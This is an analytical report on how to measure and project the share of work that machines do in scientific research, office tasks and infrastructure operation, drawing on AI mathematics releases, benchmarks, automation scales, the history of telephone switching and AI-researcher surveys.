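Forming hypotheses and analysing data can merge into one step when AI does both. In the enzyme project, 950 agents searched DNA data for 21 hours, and one of them found the pattern that became the hypothesis. Anthropic estimates that such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months, but nobody has run the comparison.

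The evidence on designing experiments is thinner. Buntz (2025), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*, reports that Claude scored 0.83 on a test of understanding laboratory protocols, against 0.79 for people. Designing an experiment requires this understanding but is much harder. The same announcement claims that the drug company Novo Nordisk cut the time it takes to write clinical study documentation from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Both figures come from the vendor, Anthropic.

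People still do most of the work in physical experiments. In the enzyme project, for example, people did the laboratory tests. Some laboratories combine robots with software that chooses the next experiment, but the robots carry out procedures that engineers have adapted for them.

Review has changed most in mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in steps small enough for a computer to check. Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow work for experts. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and in November the company announced that it could now do this in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The startup Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups, a proof tens of thousands of pages long, and reported finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Biology has no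 comparable check, because software cannot confirm from a paper's text that an enzyme works as described.

Any single figure for the share of scientific work that machines do depends on the mix of fields. Suppose physical experiments take 40% of the hours in a biology project. By Amdahl's law, machines that did everything else instantly would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. In pure mathematics, which has no physical experiments, the same machines might do nearly all the work.

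### Four indicators of AI use in science

The easiest indicator to collect is the share of papers that use AI methods. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, trained a language model to recognise such papers and applied it to 41 million publications in the natural sciences. They found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while AI-assisted work covered a narrower range of topics. The indicator gives equal weight to a paper in which a neural network classified some images and one in which AI did most of the research. It also misses unreported AI use. The threefold difference in output may partly reflect which scientists take up AI, so it doesn't show that AI did two thirds of their work.

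Researchers can also look for traces of AI in the text. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) compared how often certain words appeared in biomedical abstracts before and after the release of ChatGPT. Some words that language models favour, such as "delves", suddenly became much more common. From this excess, the paper estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. This is a lower bound, because many authors will have edited out the typical words or used models that don't favour them. But even a perfect detector would only measure AI use in writing. It would count a scientist who spends two years on an experiment and has a chatbot polish the abstract, but miss one who has AI analyse all the data and then writes the paper without it.

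The output of self-driving laboratories measures the stage that the other indicators leave out. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mixed and heated powders and software interpreted the results and chose the next recipe. The paper reported that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, or more than two a day. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the compounds was new. In their view, the software had often mistaken known materials for the predicted ones. Whichever side was right, robots did the physical work, so the machine share of laboratory tasks was high. The dispute was about the analysis, and throughput figures don't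 show whether the analysis is correct.

Results credited to AI come closest to what most people mean by machines doing science, but the credit is often wrong or incomplete. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains why the claim was false. The owner of a website had listed the problems as open because he didn't know of any solutions, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Its useful contribution was searching the literature.

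Credit also depends on who publishes first. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own because of rumours that an AI proof was coming. A count of results would credit each problem to whoever finished first, even if the other side was only days behind. It would also leave out failed attempts unless companies disclose them, which is one reason OpenAI's October release is useful.

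### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which it sorted into 372 families of related results. An internal model had produced them during an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company released the results it judged significant enough. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000.

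Leech and colleagues also report that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%, and that 42% have a complete Lean proof. If all three percentages refer to the 372 families, the counts are as follows.

| Result | Number | Share of the 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Published in some form | 372 | 9% |
| Claimed as full solutions | about 234 | 6% |
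| With a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 4% |

The model may have solved more of the 4,000 problems than OpenAI chose to publish, so its success rate may be higher than 9%. Other accounts give different figures for the Lean proofs. Quanta Magazine says about a third of the results had them, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative as saying that about half of the results appeared without full verification. These sources may be counting different things, such as families or single manuscripts. At least about half of the results, and possibly most, had no complete machine check when OpenAI released them.

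#### What has been verified since October

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. The bigger concern is that the manuscripts rely on each other, so one error could invalidate several results. For example, the 62-page solution of a version of Hilbert's tenth problem depends on two other new results in the release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October.

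The most famous result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, and an outsider has replicated the accompanying Lean proof. Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Independent mathematicians ran that proof through several Lean checkers and found every step valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The full hypothesis implies OpenAI's weaker October result, which now has two separate proofs.

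Another October manuscript proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two large n × n matrices grows no faster than roughly n to the power 2.25. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that on 24 November OpenAI published a proof that 2.25 is the exact exponent, with the main claims written in Lean. The proof includes the October result.

Progress has been slower elsewhere. The release contained a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. Nobody had verified it by the end of November, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his own work, but he wasn't sure anyone understood the proof. In late November, Infobae still gave 42% as the share with Lean proofs, and there seems to be no newer count. A few prominent results have become much more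 secure since October, but the status of most others has changed little.

#### How much a machine check proves

Lean checks that each step follows from the one before, but people still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for the release as a whole. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean code for an earlier OpenAI proof, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the code did solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

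Checking the statement takes far less work than checking the whole proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how a committee of five physicists assessed OpenAI's claim to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound. The committee examined whether the Lean code matched the problem. They accepted the proof but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version. Machines did almost all of the checking, but explaining why the result is true was left for later.

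#### Who did the work

OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper was the response of a single AI agent to a single prompt. If so, the machine share of the work between posing a problem and writing the proof was close to 100%. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland replies that such claims are unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. OpenAI has published prompts for only ten of the proofs.

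A more general objection is that AI proofs depend on ideas people had already developed. In August, OpenAI had presented ten earlier results by its model Astra, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Nobody reduces a human mathematician's share for building on earlier work, but if an uncited paper supplied the decisive idea, the AI system did less of the work than the announcement suggested. To judge this, an expert in each field has to compare the proof with the literature, and few experts have had time to do so for hundreds of manuscripts.

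The 372 problems also differ in importance. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found only seven relevant. But Leech and colleagues note that the release claims to solve 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, according to a list compiled by AI systems. Measuring the machine share by output would require weighting major theorems against minor ones, and mathematicians have no agreed scale for this.

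### The enzyme system that two groups claim

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system centres on a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene lies next to a repeating pattern of DNA, somewhat like the pattern in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic called the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, and said Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

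The agents examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, selected about 3,500 and narrowed those to the 20 most compelling, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claims only to have discovered the pattern and the associated parts. Nobody has yet established what the system does or whether it can edit genes, and the work has not been peer reviewed.

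Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years without publishing, and had found the key components more than a year earlier. For three years they had also been using Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared their main findings with it. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. According to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the company replied that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no published work describing the system.

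There is no public evidence that Mestre's findings reached the model. If they didn't, the agents independently found in 21 hours something that the Copenhagen specialists had thought worth years of study. That would be good evidence of capability, although the group's four years probably covered much more than this one search. If the findings did reach the model, the agents may only have recovered what people had already discovered. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing its exact prompts and the agents' records, and by letting an outsider search the training data for the Copenhagen material. Mestre's group could help by publishing dated drafts.

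Deciding who was first would not determine the machine share, because both people and AI contributed to each group's work. Claude wrote some of the Copenhagen group's code and text, while people chose the family of enzymes and did the laboratory tests for Anthropic. Rather than count the discovery as entirely human or entirely AI, a forecaster would do better to record the stages separately, with the search as machine work, the laboratory tests as human work, and the origin of the central idea as disputed.

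### Tests of AI on office work

Researchers who study office work can avoid many of these disputes by giving AI systems and people the same assignments and having experts compare the work. Three such tests produced very different results.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write assignments based on their own work, such as preparing legal briefs, spreadsheets or slides. Other professionals compared the AI system's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which. When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in about 48% of cases. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5.2 reached about 71% in December. Each assignment comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, so GDPval doesn't measure the work of finding out what a client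 wants or revising the product afterwards.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on whole projects. It uses 240 jobs that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, video animation, game development and data analysis. On average, a job had taken a person almost 29 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. That score is more than a year old, so it is better evidence of how the tests differ than of what current systems can do.

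*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the three studies, uses tasks from O\*NET, the US database of occupations. GPT-4 first selected tasks in which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. The team wrote two concrete examples of each task, and five models attempted each example. People with experience in the job rated the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant that a manager would find the answer minimally sufficient without edits, 8 meant average quality and 9 superior quality. The wider project covers more than 10,000 tasks, but the preliminary results use just over 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings.

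About 60% of the answers scored 7 or more. The average ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the sample excludes purely physical tasks. These averages include small and old models as well as leading ones, and nothing newer than GPT-5 and its contemporaries, so they probably understate what the best systems can do now.

The share of answers that pass depends more on the quality standard than on the length of the task. The curves that Mertens and colleagues fitted imply that for tasks that take a person one hour, about 63% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 52% were at least average and 28% were superior. For 40-hour tasks, the minimally sufficient share falls only to 51%. A company that needs only adequate work could therefore give machines many more tasks than one that sells expert work.

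AI scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which needs explaining if it does so well on week-long tasks. One possible reason is that a project fails if any essential part of it fails. If each project had seven essential parts and AI did each one acceptably 60% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete 2.8% of the projects (0.6 to the power of 7). But the O\*NET results suggest that length alone matters much less than this calculation implies. The type of work is probably at least as important, since many of the freelance jobs require drawings, video or working software, while the O\*NET answers are text. The Remote Labor Index also compares the AI system's work with a professional's finished product, which is a higher standard than "minimally sufficient".

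Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 80% to 95% on most of their text-based tasks by 2029 if progress continues at the pace of the past two years. They regard this as an upper bound and expect near-perfect performance to take several years longer. They caution that success rates don't translate directly into shares of jobs. For example, if AI gets 60% of a lawyer's tasks right but nobody knows in advance which ones, the lawyer still has to check them all.

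### Technical potential and actual use

Estimates of technical potential cover the whole economy, but they rest on judgements about what technology can do, not on tests of finished work. McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* compares the abilities each work activity requires with those of existing technology, across about 800 occupations. It concludes that machines could in theory do activities that take up 57% of US work hours, 44% through "agents" and 13% through "robots". Both terms cover older kinds of automation as well as AI. The estimate includes technology that has worked only in a laboratory. McKinsey stresses that the estimate is not a forecast of job losses and that adoption may take decades.

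Non-physical work makes up about 65% of all hours in McKinsey's data, so the 44 points for agents are about two thirds of it (44 / 65 = 68%). The comparable figure for physical work is 37% (13 / 35). The technical potential for cognitive labour is therefore higher than the headline figure for all work.

The percentage covers only the hours people work now, so it leaves out work machines have already taken over. If companies automated every activity that machines can now do, those hours would drop out of the total, and the technical potential of the remaining work would be zero until the technology improved or new automatable work appeared. A low technical potential in 2100 could therefore mean that machines were already doing nearly everything they could.

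Actual use is far lower. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports from a national survey that US workers spent about 5.7% of all work hours using generative AI in August 2025. That is a tenth of the technical potential McKinsey estimates, although McKinsey's figure also counts robots and other software.

| Source | What it counts | Base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
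| GDPval | AI's work is at least as good as an expert's | Well-specified tasks in 44 occupations | 48% (September 2025), 71% (December 2025) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Answer is minimally sufficient without edits | Text-based O\*NET tasks | about 60% across all models |
| Remote Labor Index | Client would accept the finished project | Freelance projects | 2.5% (October 2025) |
| McKinsey Global Institute | Existing technology could do the activity | All US work hours | 57% |
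| Bick, Blandin and Deming | A person uses generative AI | All US work hours | 5.7% (August 2025) |

Even the 5.7% doesn't measure the share of work machines do, because it counts the time people spend using AI without separating assistance from automation. An hour spent correcting a poor AI draft counts the same as an hour in which a worker uses AI to finish a day's work. An agent that runs all night without supervision adds nothing to the total. As companies move from assistance to automation, the time people spend using AI could fall while machines do more of the work.

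Employment figures are no better as a substitute. McKinsey notes that the number of radiologists in the United States grew by about 3% a year from 2017 to 2024, while hospitals were adopting AI to analyse scans. Machines' share of image analysis can rise along with the number of radiologists, because patients need more scans and radiologists spend more time on difficult cases. Measuring the machine share in radiology would require recording whether a person or a machine did each part of the work on a sample of scans, much as Anthropic's index is meant to do for AI research.

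## Measuring the share in running infrastructure

Machines have controlled parts of infrastructure for more than a century, so their share of this work starts higher than their share of research. Metro and telecom companies rate their own automation on published scales, but each scale covers only part of the work, and its levels are not percentages.

### Four parts of the work

Running infrastructure involves four kinds of work. Moment-to-moment control keeps the system stable, for instance by matching power generation to demand or keeping trains a safe distance apart. Planning covers timetables, maintenance schedules and reserve capacity for the coming hours, months or years. Fault response means finding out what has gone wrong and restoring service. Physical maintenance is the inspection, repair and replacement of equipment.

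Machines do nearly all of the moment-to-moment control in modern systems because the information arrives as measurements, engineers know the correct response in advance, and people would often be too slow. In planning, software calculates the options and people usually choose among them. Machines also handle many common faults, such as a short circuit that a breaker cuts off, but people take over when the cause is unclear or several things fail at once.

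People still do most of the physical maintenance, because damaged equipment can be almost anywhere and in almost any condition. AI's ability to answer questions about repairs is a poor guide to how much of this work machines can do, because AI may be able to explain how to replace a pump long before a robot can replace one in a flooded basement. In the tests by Mertens and colleagues, for instance, AI's high scores for maintenance and repair came only from text-based tasks.

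### Power grids

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so power stations have to match demand continuously. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its standard value, which is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. Devices at the power stations respond within seconds and stop the fall. Automatic generation control (AGC) then brings the frequency back to normal.

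AGC is software that works separately for each balancing area, a part of the grid in which one organisation balances supply and demand. Every few seconds it measures the frequency and the power flowing to and from neighbouring areas, and calculates the area control error. Leaving out small corrections, such as the one for metering errors, the formula used in North America is:

area control error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

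B measures how much the area should help when the frequency of the whole grid drifts. It is a negative number, in megawatts (MW) per 0.1 hertz.

Suppose an area should be exporting 500 MW but exports only 450, while the frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of 60. With B at −100, the error is −50 − 20 = −70 MW. The area needs to produce 70 MW more, 50 to meet its scheduled exports and 20 to help restore the frequency. AGC divides the increase among the power stations under its control and repeats the calculation a few seconds later, without needing anyone to approve each adjustment.

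People decide much of what AGC takes as given, including the export schedule and which power stations are available. They also decide when a line can be switched off for repairs, and whether to cut off some customers to prevent a wider blackout. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets binding standards for the grid, requires certified operators for this work. NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* includes balancing supply and demand, controlling voltage, scheduling exchanges with other areas and handling emergencies among the areas of competence. Operators have to be able to follow the balancing even where AGC does it. Certrec's *A Primer on NERC's Reliability Standards* describes one standard that covers how the data for the area control error are collected and passed on to the operator.

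Counting decisions would be misleading here. If AGC makes an adjustment every four seconds, it makes 21,600 a day. If the operators make 50 decisions that day, the machine share is 99.8%, although one of those 50 may determine whether a city has power.

### Metro lines

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 62290 defines grades of automation (GoA) for urban railways. The grades depend on which basic functions of running a train are handled by staff and which by the system.

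| Grade | What the system does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Nothing | Drive on sight, like a tram in street traffic |
| GoA1 | Enforces safe speeds and distances | Drive the train |
| GoA2 | Also drives the train between stations | Watch the track from the cab, handle the doors and take over if needed |
| GoA3 | Also watches the track | Travel on board to handle the doors and emergencies |
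| GoA4 | Runs the train with no staff on board | Supervise from a control centre and help in emergencies |

The International Association of Public Transport (UITP) and the consultancy Roland Berger counted 1,686 km of GoA4 lines in 2023, or 9% of the length of all metro routes, according to Rolling Stock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030*. Railway Pro's *Study* gives a figure of more than 2,300 km from the transport operator RATP Dev. The difference may come from new lines, a wider definition or both.

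The share depends heavily on the unit. An earlier UITP count, in International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*, found 53 unattended lines in 36 cities. The lines made up 6% of the world's metro infrastructure, but the cities were almost a quarter of the 157 with a metro. Neither figure accounts for passengers. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) distinguishes lines whose trains carry more than 700 people from lines with much smaller trains, but a kilometre of either counts equally towards total length.

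In March 2018 there were just over 1,000 km of unattended lines, and UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2018) projected that the length would triple by 2022 if all confirmed projects kept to schedule. By 2023 it had grown by only about two thirds. The older projection of 2,200 km by 2025 may have come closer, if RATP Dev's figure is comparable. The current projection of more than 3,400 km by 2030 again adds planned projects (about 1,750 km) to existing lines. A forecaster should therefore allow for delays, especially since adding up projects makes no allowance for cancellations.

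These projections stop in 2030, and extending them to 2100 would require an assumption about converting old lines. Building a new driverless line is easier than converting one that millions of people use every day, and RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* describes converting a line without disrupting service as a major challenge.

A fully unattended metro can still employ many people. RATP Dev recommends a "visible and reassuring human presence" to win passengers' trust, and people still repair the track, trains and stations. The grades don't cover this work or timetable planning, so even if every metro in the world reached GoA4, we would know only that machines did all the driving, not what share of the total work they did.

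### Telecom networks

TM Forum, an association of telecom companies and their suppliers, rates automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The scale follows the steps of a job, from carrying out an action to monitoring the network, analysing what is wrong and deciding what to do.

| Level | What software does |
|---|---|
| 0 (manual) | At most provides tools, while people do every step |
| 1 (assisted) | Carries out some repetitive actions |
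| 2 (partial) | Carries out routine actions and helps to monitor the network |
| 3 (conditional) | Monitors the network and helps people to analyse problems and decide |
| 4 (high) | Also analyses problems and decides, in selected scenarios |
| 5 (full) | Does every step in all scenarios |

An autonomy level applies to a defined job, not a whole network, as Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) points out. A company could truthfully announce Level 4 when its software detects and fixes only one kind of radio fault and staff handle all the others by hand.

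Progress seems to have accelerated recently. A TM Forum report hosted by Nokia, apparently from around 2024, placed most operators between Levels 2 and 3. In March 2026, TM Forum's *Assessing CSPs' progress towards Level 4 autonomous networks* described operators as increasingly declaring and validating Level 4. TM Forum had presented 37 certificates for progress towards that level in November 2025, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks, says TM Forum*. The validated results were for specific parts of the network.

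In a survey cited in Bain's *Accelerating Autonomous Networks*, 20% of operators reported Level 4 or 5 in selected areas. The share of work done by machines could be much smaller. If all operators were the same size and each of these had automated a tenth of its work, the total would be 2%. The operators also rated themselves. So do companies that use TM Forum's evaluation tool, of which there were 45 according to Bain's *Is Your Telco Winning the Race to Autonomous Networks*. Those companies at least answer the same questions, but telecom companies advertise their levels to investors and customers, so independent certificates are better evidence.

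### Data centres

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre needs constant cooling. In a conventional system, sensors measure temperatures and a controller adjusts fans, pumps and chillers to keep them within fixed limits. An AI system can also learn from past data how each combination of settings affects energy use, then choose the one that uses the least energy while keeping the equipment safe. In 2018, Google announced that a system from its sister company DeepMind was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. An earlier version had only recommended settings for staff to apply, so this was a move from assistance to automation, though people could still take over at any time.

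Software also handles many faults. When a server stops responding, the program that manages the cluster restarts that server's work on another machine, often before anyone notices. AI agents could also handle faults that have no fixed remedy. An agent can read the error logs, compare the failure with earlier ones and suggest a cause. If it has permission, it can also undo a faulty software update. A technician still has to replace a broken cooling pump.

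The companies' own incident records would be a good source for the machine share of fault response, provided the forecaster weights each incident by the time a person would need to resolve it. For example, a data centre might have 1,000 faults a month. Software resolves 950 of them by restarting a program, which would take a person five minutes each time, and engineers spend four hours on each of the other 50. The machine share is 95% of the faults, but only 28% of the working time people would need for all of them (79 of 279 hours). An AI agent that took over half of the difficult faults would raise the machine share by 2.5 percentage points when measured by faults and by 36 points when measured by working time.

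### Why the levels don't average into one share

Averaging the metro grades and telecom levels would give a meaningless figure for infrastructure. Both scales are ordered, but their steps are not equal. Going from GoA3 to GoA4 removes the attendant from the train, while going from Level 3 to Level 4 has software take over decisions in some scenarios. GoA4 is also the top of its scale, while Level 4 has another level above it. And a grade describes how trains run on a line, while a level may describe a single job that takes up a small part of a company's working hours.

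To calculate a combined share, the forecaster would estimate the machine share of each of the four parts of the work, then weight each part by the hours people would need to do all of that part. The percentages below are invented for illustration, and only the weights differ between the two systems.

| Part of the work | Machine share | Weight in system A | Weight in system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment-to-moment control | 95% | 40% | 10% |
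| Planning | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Fault response | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Physical maintenance | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| **Whole system** | | **about 50%** | **about 24%** |

Both systems have equally good machines, but the overall share is twice as high in system A because it needs less physical maintenance. A water company with thousands of kilometres of old pipes probably resembles system B. The weight of control is also the hardest to estimate, because nobody could do AGC's work by hand at its present speed. It is therefore best to publish the four shares separately and to include a combined figure only with its weights.

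### The ninety-year automation of telephone switching

Telephone switching is one of the few infrastructure jobs whose automation can be followed from beginning to end. In the early telephone network, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, took so long to replace these operators with machines.

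| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invents a mechanical switch |
| Early 1900s | AT&T's trials of automatic equipment fail to show enough savings or better service |
| 1917 | AT&T starts advising its local companies to use mechanical switching in large cities |
| 1919 | AT&T installs its first dial telephones, in Norfolk, Virginia |
| 1930 | 32% of AT&T's system is on dial |
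| 1940 | 60% is on dial |
| 1978 | AT&T converts its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California |

The first thirty years went partly into improving the equipment, because machines did not match the speed and accuracy of manual switching until the late 1910s. But AT&T also had to change much of the rest of its business. Operators also timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who didn't know a number. Callers were used to asking for an exchange by name, so AT&T put letters on the dial and had them enter the start of the name. It also needed new telephones, directories and sometimes buildings, and it had to teach the public to dial.

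Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such connections can block automation. Suppose automating either of two linked tasks saves 10 cents per call, but the company loses 15 cents per call when a machine does one task and a person does the other. Automating the switching alone then makes each call 5 cents more expensive. Automating both tasks saves 20 cents, but the company has to pay for two sets of machines before it saves anything. A machine can therefore be better than a person at a task for years without being worth installing.

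Town size mattered more over the next sixty years. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, or more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. In the model, the cost of manual switching grows with this number, so a city with ten times as many subscribers saves about a hundred times as much by automating. In Feigenbaum and Gross's sample, 98% of the 50 largest cities had at least some dial service by 1940, compared with 7% of the cities outside the largest 500. More than two fifths of Americans then lived in rural areas, where automation saved little until the equipment improved or the local network grew.

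Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation encouraged AT&T to buy equipment, since the company could use the expense to justify higher prices. This counters the objection that AT&T was slow because it was a regulated monopoly with little reason to cut costs. State-run telephone services took about as long. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia's change lasted from 1912 to 1991. The Depression and the Second World War slowed AT&T down, but they were too short to explain the whole delay.

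In 1940, congressional hearings raised the prospect that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years", but it took another 38 years. Job losses were also hard to project. AT&T's engineers had expected machines to reduce the need for operators by 70–80%. In the smaller cities where Feigenbaum and Gross measured the effect, the first conversion to dial reduced the number of operators by only nearly half, because people still handled long-distance calls and enquiries. The companies also hired more clerks and mechanics, so total telephone employment fell by only about 30%.

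Some technologies spread much faster than dial telephones did. Feigenbaum and Gross mention antibiotics, which doctors could use without changing how they worked. AI software may also avoid the problem of small towns, because a company can copy it to every site at little cost, whereas AT&T had to equip each exchange. But the software can only control a water network that has sensors and motorised valves, and someone has to install those. It seems reasonable to project that AI will spread faster than dial telephones did where control rooms are already digital, and to assume a delay of decades elsewhere.

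A fixed list of tasks would mislead here too. Machines now do almost all the switching on a list from 1910, but running a modern network includes much work that did not exist then.

### Legal requirements for human operators

Rules can keep people in a job even after machines are able to do it. NERC requires grid organisations to staff each real-time position that affects reliability with a certified operator. Someone without a certificate may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for the tasks. NERC treats any failure to staff a position this way as its most severe category of violation. In a petition to the US energy regulator, NERC said that system operators have primary responsibility for running the grid in real time.

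A company could automate nearly every task and still comply with the standard, as long as certified people filled the positions that remained. The standard doesn't specify how many positions a control room needs or how much of the analysis can be left to software. People would still officially make all the final decisions.

The European Union's AI Act instead regulates the AI system itself. It classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list doesn't mention railways, which have their own EU safety legislation. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. AI that only reduces a data centre's cooling bill may well fall outside the category. The law firm McCann FitzGerald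 describes the Commission's draft guidelines as a "narrow gateway" to high-risk status in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk AI systems to allow effective human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too readily, override its output and bring it to a safe stop. But the article doesn't require anyone to approve each action of an AI system that helps run a power grid. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two qualified people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Requiring similar confirmation for infrastructure would make automatic control impossible wherever the system has to react within seconds.

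These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other uses on the same list. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. A privately owned water company could therefore keep running an older AI system for decades without meeting the requirements.

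Both sets of rules depend on the people in charge still being able to step in, which becomes doubtful if they lose their skills after years of watching a machine do the work. The rules may also change many times before 2100. If the machine share is measured by final decisions, a single amendment could move it from zero to nearly 100% without any change in the machines, so projecting it requires forecasting legislation as well as technology.

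## Projecting the share from expert surveys

One way to project the machine share to 2100 is to ask experts. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked published AI researchers the same core questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The surveys asked when machines will be able to do everything that people do at work, rather than about the machine share itself. Two versions of that question produced answers decades apart, so what the surveys imply for 2100 depends largely on which version is used.

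### From three answers to one date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round of the survey, which was answered by 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Some estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated the date of full automation of labour, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern what is feasible, not what companies adopt, and ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror.

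The team phrased each question in two ways. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance that the milestone had arrived to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (fixed probabilities). The other half estimated the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for occupations (fixed years). Each respondent thus gave three points on a curve of probability over time, which rises from zero towards 100%.

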